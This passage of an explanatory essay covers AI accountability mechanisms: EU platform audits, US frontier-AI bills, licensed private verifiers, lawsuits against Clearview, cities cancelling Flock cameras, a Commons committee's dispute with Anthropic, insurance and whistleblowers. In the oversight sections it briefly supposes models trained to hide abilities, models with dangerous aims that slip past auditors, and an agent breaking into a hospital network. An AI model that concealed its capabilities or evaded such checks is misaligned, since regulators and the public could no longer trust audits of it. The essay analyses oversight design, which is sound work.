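Europe has longer experience with compulsory audits of online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must then pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, which range from explaining why it removed a post to reducing risks to elections and children.

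Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform gives users no working way to appeal when it deletes their posts. The auditor gives a negative conclusion on that duty, which makes the overall opinion negative too, and recommends a fix. The platform has a month to set out in writing what it will do or justify doing something else. It must send the audit report and its response to the Commission, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential details only from the public versions. The Commission can then investigate and fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

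This design goes further than the White House accord on almost every point. The platform must let auditors see relevant data, enter its premises and question its staff. The fee can't depend on the result. An auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or the year after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next time.

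Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. These firms know how to test whether an appeal button works and whether staff answered appeals on time. The Act also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a recommendation system meets that test for teenagers' mental health. The platform can also supply its own benchmarks for compliance, as the camera company in the invented inspectorate supplied its own definition of a false alert.

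It is unclear how much audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have contributed to penalties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The Commission opened that case in 2023, before any platform had published an audit under the Act, and built it with its own investigators. The audits may still have led platforms to fix problems without publicity.

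### The bills in Congress

American legislators have spent much of 2026 working out how to combine private audits with federal power. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have run a system of independent verification organisations, private companies authorised to audit frontier developers. A verifier would monitor a developer continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If the verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release.

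In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would place heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits. It was partly intended to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

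According to Hashim and colleagues, the three current proposals would all create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

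The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increased its models' abilities, and could require people to keep a meaningful role in AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the act's three sponsors, calls it a "floor" for state laws. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported.

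An understaffed regulator would fail differently under each bill. Under MONITOR, a model can't be released until somebody approves it, so the regulator would either delay every developer or approve models it hadn't understood. Under the June draft, a model could be released unless a verifier objected and an attorney general persuaded a court to block it in time, so the same shortage would let dangerous models through. A regulator under MONITOR would also face strong pressure to approve, because developers would complain loudly about a delay, while a dangerous release might go unnoticed for months.

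SAFE AI needs the most public expertise, because the government's own staff would do the testing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That might be long enough to recruit evaluators, but several generations of models could appear in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, before most of the people who could advise on using them well had been hired.

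AI companies are trying to influence federal legislation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes an OpenAI blueprint, published the same week as the June draft, that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set the standards and to make independent audits compulsory.

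None of these proposals will become law soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, offers a theory behind licensed verifiers. It proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes and license the regulators. They would compete for clients, each using its own methods, but would lose their licences if their clients failed to achieve the outcomes.

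Suppose the city council overseeing the invented camera network sets a limit of 50 false alerts a day and licenses three private regulators. One tests each software update on thousands of dirty number plates, another reads the company's logs every night, and the third sends former guards into the control room. The camera company chooses and pays one regulator. If the third regulator's clients keep exceeding the limit, the council withdraws that regulator's licence and the clients have to move to another. The council can do this without learning how to test plate-reading software, but it does need a trustworthy count of false alerts.

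The argument for such a market rests on five premises.

1. *Governments don't know enough to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date.* This is broadly true, although Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can learn a good deal about models if it pays for the staff. The premise is stronger for legislatures than for specialist bodies.

2. *Companies shouldn't set the rules themselves.* The public can't vote on a company's policy, and the company gains from a lenient one. OpenAI's choice of its own threshold for warning the police is an example.

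3. *Governments can define good outcomes and measure them.* This holds for false alerts or car crashes, which happen often enough to count. It fails for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe per developer every 1,000 years, and there are five developers. A private regulator that oversaw all five and let the risk rise tenfold would still go 20 years, on average, before the first catastrophe. Until then its record would look perfect.

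4. *Competition will make private regulators better.* A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect faults can win clients, so it has a reason to invest in research that a public agency might not fund. But it can also win clients by finding fewer faults, as the auditors in Gujarat did. With only a handful of developers to serve, a regulator that upset one of them could lose a fifth of its market.

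5. *The government can tell good private regulators from bad ones.* Everything else depends on this, because a private regulator that doesn't fear losing its licence has only its clients to please.

For frontier AI, the third premise is the weakest. A government could replace the missing outcome with things it can count now, such as test environments found to be open to the internet, or days between an incident and its report. These counts would be useful, but they measure carelessness better than the chance of a catastrophe. A private regulator could bring its clients close to zero on every count and still overlook a model with dangerous aims.

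The Washington Examiner article argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of only funding CAISI, because the necessary tests don't exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. Several competing verifiers might well invent more tests than a single public agency would. But until they succeed, CAISI will have no settled way to judge which verifier's tests work.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm done by its AI. The bill didn't become law that year. Offering this defence would attract developers without compelling them to take part, but it makes lenient certification more harmful. If a careless certifier approved a dangerous system,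 a person injured by that system might lose their case as a result.

### Can a state that can't judge companies judge their auditors?

The main objection to all these schemes is that they only replace the problem of checking companies with the problem of checking auditors. To judge an auditor's work, the state must be able to test the model and see whether the auditor's findings are right. If it could do that, it wouldn't need the auditor.

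People often judge experts without sharing their expertise. In England and Wales, a public body called the Legal Services Board oversees the regulators that discipline lawyers, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. The Board hired a law firm in Northern Ireland to examine how the Authority had handled the warning signs. The review, published in 2024, found that the Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently.

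The Board needed the Authority's files and an outsider able to read them, not greater skill than the Authority at tracing stolen money. But by then the clients' money was gone. An overseer that identifies poor regulators only after they fail would be a bad fit for frontier AI, so it matters how much an overseer with few experts can do beforehand.

#### What needs less expertise

Licensing needs some expertise, but mostly at the start. Officials can check an applicant's staff, funding and past work, though PSIRA's experience suggests that paper checks miss a lot. A practical examination would be harder to fake. A university could build a small test system and plant ten faults in it, such as an open connection or a model trained to hide an ability. An applicant that found only three would fail. Designing the examination takes skill, and the university would have to plant new faults each time,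 but anyone with a list of the faults could mark it.

Randomly re-checking auditors' findings takes only a few skilled people, who don't have to work for the regulator. Suppose licensed auditors make 200 findings of fact a year about five developers, and re-checking each one takes two engineers four weeks. Re-checking them all would occupy about 35 engineers full-time, but a random fifth would occupy only seven. An auditor that made 40 findings a year, three of them false, would have about a 50 percent chance of being caught in one year and about 75 percent over two. For a question such as whether an environment was open to the internet, the regulator only has to see whether the two answers differ.

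Enforcing conflict-of-interest rules takes even less technical knowledge. A lawyer or an accountant can find out who owns an auditor, what else it sells to the developer and where its staff worked last year. The Digital Services Act has rules of this kind. An official can also check whether an audit report arrived on time, though not under the White House accord, which sets no deadline. Deciding which companies a law covers should be easier for frontier AI than it was under New York City's Local Law 144, since few companies can afford to train such models and their revenue is usually known.

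The state could also take over the choice of auditor. Random assignment requires a list of licensed auditors and a way to draw names from it. None of the American and European designs in the table assigns auditors to companies at random.

#### What a small staff can't avoid

Setting outcomes is much harder. A legislature can decide that a model must not help an amateur make a biological weapon, but someone then has to define "help", including whether it covers a model that gets nine of ten steps right but misses the difficult one. A strict definition might keep a useful medical model off the market, while a loose one would permit what the legislature meant to ban. If the regulator can't work this out, it will probably adopt a developer's definition, and even an expert auditor would then check for the wrong thing.

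Interpreting a disputed finding is even harder. A verifier might report that a new model can break into a hospital's network without human help, and the developer might reply that the verifier gave the model a map of the network, which a real attacker wouldn't have. If another verifier repeats the test without the map and the model fails, both results may be correct. The regulator then has to decide how easily attackers could get such a map, perhaps within 30 days, while the developer loses sales. If the regulator blocks the model, the developer can challenge the decision in court, where the judge will expect reasons.

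METR's reviews of Anthropic would present a similar problem. METR agreed with the company, but its reassurance depended on the current model being too weak to do great harm. A regulator that recorded only the verdict would miss this reason to ask Anthropic for better safeguards before its next model.

The objection therefore holds for the decisions that matter most but not for much of the daily work, since private auditors could do most of the testing. The state would still need a core of people able to set outcomes and settle disputes. To help meet that need, the June draft bill would have funded a body of technical experts within government to validate audit results, according to the Cato Institute. The Institute for Law & AI puts the proposed funding for CAISI at $100 million a year, about nine times its present budget.

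Hiring those people won't make them independent. *Trust but Verify* lists its contributors' later jobs. One is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but a regulator, an auditor and a developer may all hire from the same few hundred people. Conflict-of-interest rules that cover only auditors would therefore miss an official who hopes to work for the developer next year.

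The funding is the part of such a bill that Congress could most easily drop. If Congress created the verification organisations without the $100 million, CAISI would receive a report from every verifier at least twice a year but have few staff able to judge whether to believe it.

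## Who else can hold these companies to account?

A regulator without the staff to read its auditors' reports would leave much of the oversight to others. Some bodies that already put pressure on AI companies, such as courts and city councils, employ no AI experts. But a few of them have forced bigger changes than the regulators have.

### Courts and the faces in Clearview's database

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs from public websites and measures the faces in them. Few of the people pictured have ever dealt with the company. Clearview's customers, mainly police forces, can upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to the source pages. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images.

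Privacy regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch regulator, which imposed €30.5 million of this, also banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned that companies working with it could face heavy fines, Fortune (2024) reported. The Greek investigative newsroom Solomon (2025) found that Clearview had paid none of the fines by April 2025. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU, which would leave regulators little to seize. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, which could expose Clearview's executives to prison.

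Britain's regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview challenged the regulator's power to impose the fine, and the regulator lost before one tribunal in 2023 but partly won before a higher one in 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three-day appeal hearing in October 2026. British privacy law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring how people in the UK behave. Clearview argues that it doesn't monitor anyone, and that the law doesn't cover work for foreign police forces anyway. The charity Privacy International replied that only governments can claim that exemption. The regulators understood the technology well enough, but they had trouble enforcing the law against a company on another continent.

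American plaintiffs had an easier target. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces. Anyone scanned without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under this law with groups that work with sex workers, Latina women and survivors of sexual exploitation.

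The case ended in May 2022 with a court order that Clearview agreed to. According to the ACLU, the order permanently bars the company from offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. It also bars sales to any Illinois body, including the police, for five years, until May 2027. Under the *signed consent order* (2022), the permanent ban lapses if the law changes to allow such sales.

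The ACLU needed little technical evidence to get this result. It had to show only that Clearview had scanned people's faces without their consent, not how often the company picks the wrong person. When a legislature writes a rule this simple, a court can apply it without help from engineers.

A separate group of lawsuits sought money for everyone in the database, but the plaintiffs have so far won nothing that lasted. A retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore settled for a payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company, worth about $51.75 million on a January 2024 valuation. All eight people originally chosen to represent the victims refused the deal, and the lawyers replaced them.

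In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, explained that each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the money, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. The ten-to-one ratio might have been fair, because Illinois law is much stronger, but nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The court saw nothing wrong in principle with paying victims with a stake in the company, although critics had objected that victims would then profit from more surveillance.

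### Lawsuits over chatbots

Judges have less experience with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech, and let claims that the product was defective go ahead. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those claims.

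Courts can order AI companies to disclose information. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI, a judge has already ordered the release of the attacker's chat records, which British Columbia had asked for but failed to get. The judge didn't need to understand how ChatGPT works to do this.

The plaintiffs will need much more expertise to win damages. They may have to prove that a safer design was possible and that it would have prevented the deaths, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both points. Courts also usually hear such cases only after somebody has died. A large award would still give other developers a reason to take more care.

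### Cities that cancelled their cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases plate-reading cameras to American police forces, cities, businesses and residents' associations. A police force that joins can search cameras belonging to many others. A log records each search, including the force's name, the time and the reason the officer typed in. Because police departments hold copies of these logs, people can request them under public-records laws.

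In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of a log from Danville, Illinois, which recorded searches by police forces across the country. It found more than 4,000 searches that local or state police had made for federal agencies or that seemed to concern immigration. Federal immigration agents were benefiting from a network that their agency had no direct contract to use. 404 Media found these entries by searching a spreadsheet for words like "ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, a method that misses searches where the officer typed only "investigation".

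Many places have since dropped Flock, but the counts vary. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that have left since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The ACLU's July count was much lower, at more than 55 in a year, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026).

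The August departures and the longer period explain part of the difference. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and decisions not to renew. It dates each one by the vote or announcement, when the cameras may still have been running. Flock said in 2025 that it served more than 5,000 communities, so even 214 departures would be only about 4 percent of the total. But the departures include the police department of Los Angeles, the country's second-largest city.

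Flock replies that its customers own their data and decide who may search it. It has also said it has no contract with ICE. But in August 2025 it acknowledged running trials with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE, and paused them. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had communicated poorly. Flock has a point about customer control, since local officers ran the searches in the Danville log. But it built a system that let an officer in one state search thousands of cameras in others, and many councils that signed up for a few cameras on local roads had probably not thought about that.

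Getting a company to remove its equipment after a contract ends can take some persistence. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025. Flock removed most of its cameras and then put them back up without permission, the Evanston RoundTable reported. The city sent a legal demand and covered the cameras until the company took them away.

Cancelling a contract may not end the surveillance. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock cameras in August 2026 and said it would not replace them. But Flock has competitors, as Centers (2026) points out in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, so another city can switch supplier and go on recording every car.

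These cities had more freedom than the security companies in Johannesburg, which can't easily do without Vumacam. They also had elected councils, so residents with no contract of their own could complain to the officials who had signed one. Residents of a city that uses ChatGPT or Claude can do the same, but public-records law would give them only the city's own files, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal logs.

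### A committee asks for the missing pages

Legislators can demand answers before anyone suffers harm, and they can change the law. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report of METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed evidence from the study, and the committee wanted to see it.

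Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), which broadly accepts METR's conclusions. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. White argues that the missing passages could help other developers move faster, but concedes that leaving them out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

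Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted there was a case for not publishing trade secrets but saw no reason a committee couldn't read them in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne added that Anthropic's worry about rivals reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

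Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they can't fine anyone who refuses, and their orders have little force abroad. In 2018 another committee couldn't get internal documents from Facebook. It got them instead from the founder of a small American software company that was suing Facebook, because he was visiting London. Byrne's committee could summon Anthropic's London staff, but they may not have the unredacted report.

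If Anthropic does hand it over, the members will need help to understand it. They could appoint a specialist adviser or ask the AI Security Institute to read it with them. Former employees know which questions a company would rather avoid, and the committee had already made good use of that knowledge in October, when it questioned people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. It then put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

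The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mainly gives advice. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI, including inadequate remedies for people harmed by AI and too little protection for whistleblowers. Ministers have to respond to the report but can reject its advice.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers have long inspected dangerous machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered, because fewer explosions meant fewer claims. An insurer of an AI company could likewise ask for test results, incident records and audit reports, then raise the premium or refuse cover if they showed too much risk.

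Insurance could work well for camera networks. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and several children at gunpoint after a plate reader confused their car with a stolen motorcycle from another state. The city agreed in 2024 to pay the family $1.9 million. If a city can expect one such $2 million claim every 50 years, a fair premium would be $40,000 a year before the insurer's costs. An insurer covering 500 cities would see about ten claims a year, and would soon learn which cities had fewer and why. It could then offer a discount to police forces whose officers check the plate by eye before they stop a car.

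AI developers are much harder to insure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion then. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but another of its sources put the figure much lower.

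Rare catastrophes are the worst problem for insurers. Suppose one insurer covers five developers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance every year of causing $100 billion of damage. A premium that matches the expected loss is $100 million a year for each developer, or $500 million for all five. On average, the first disaster would come after 200 years, which would give the insurer time to save up for it. But there is about a 5 percent chance that it would come in the first ten years, when the insurer has collected no more than $5 billion. The insurer would then go bankrupt without paying most of the victims.

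Nobody can check the one-in-1,000 figure either, because there are no past claims to compare it with. If the true chance is one in 100, the premium should be ten times higher. Spreading the risk over more customers doesn't help much, because a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of them on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities rarely start together.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has combined private insurance with limits on what the industry must pay. Each nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. A similar scheme for AI would give insurers a reason to punish ordinary carelessness, but it would leave the largest risks with the state.

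### People who leave and people who speak up

Employees know the systems and can spot problems before outsiders do, but often they can't talk about them. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on such agreements.

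Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies then signed an open letter. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for the freedom to go public until those existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, though a hotline run by the employer is a poor substitute for one that leads to a regulator.

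California's SB 53 has improved the law a little by protecting safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. But retaliation is still hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues wondering whether to speak up can tell who is right.

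In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the subject surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

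Resignations like these can start an inquiry, but they are weak evidence by themselves. The person leaving usually can't take documents, so the public has to weigh one insider's judgement against the company's. The company also loses someone willing to object, and the critic can no longer see what it does next. A whistleblower who stays and reports confidentially to a regulator would often be more useful, if the regulator has someone who can follow up.

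### Researchers and reporters

Outsiders can test some products uninvited, but they take a legal risk. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may be breaking the terms of service and can lose their account. Someone who probes a camera for security faults may be breaking computer crime law.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support. Developers give up little by making this promise, but it covers only their own actions, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. A company that decides for itself what counts as good faith could also still sue or ban a critic by claiming that the critic acted in bad faith.

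This kind of testing can reveal problems without the company's cooperation and without waiting for someone to be harmed. In December 2025, 404 Media and the researcher Benn Jordan found at least 60 of Flock's cameras streaming live on the internet without a password. Flock called this a misconfiguration of a small number of devices and said it had fixed the problem.

Reporters can't compel anyone to act, but their work often prompts the other forums to do so. The lawsuits against Clearview followed a January 2020 article in The New York Times. Cities began leaving Flock in large numbers after journalists and residents read the search logs. Reporting works best when there is a document to obtain or a device to test, and worst for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't query them and may not know they exist.

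### No contract, no vote and no standing

A person harmed by an AI system may not be a customer of any company involved, may live in another country, and may be unable to sue. American federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose false warnings had stayed in the agency's files. By the same reasoning, a driver whose number plate is wrongly on a private watch list might have no case until a guard acts on it.

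The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in 2019 that people can sue under the state's biometric law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, so the law could restrain Clearview before a wrong match had harmed a particular person.

Most people will never bring such a case themselves, so campaign groups do it for them. Privacy International acted for people in Britain, and noyb for Austrians. In the American class action, two members of the neglected nationwide group objected to the settlement with help from the consumer organisation Public Citizen, and the appeals court agreed with them. Without those two objections, the settlement would probably have stood. But campaign groups depend on donors, and the people they represent can't vote them out. They also choose their cases, so someone whose problem interests no group has nobody to act for them.

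Legislators can help by giving people a right to sue, with claims as easy to prove as those in Illinois, but such a right is harder to write for frontier AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists among the problems with existing law the difficulty of tracing what caused a harm and uncertainty about who is liable. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could show the damage, but not what went wrong inside the developer. The SAFE AI Act's rule on liability for unintended actions could spare the hospital from having to prove some of that. The hospital would still need to find out whose agent it was, either from the developer's logs or because the developer had a duty to report the incident.
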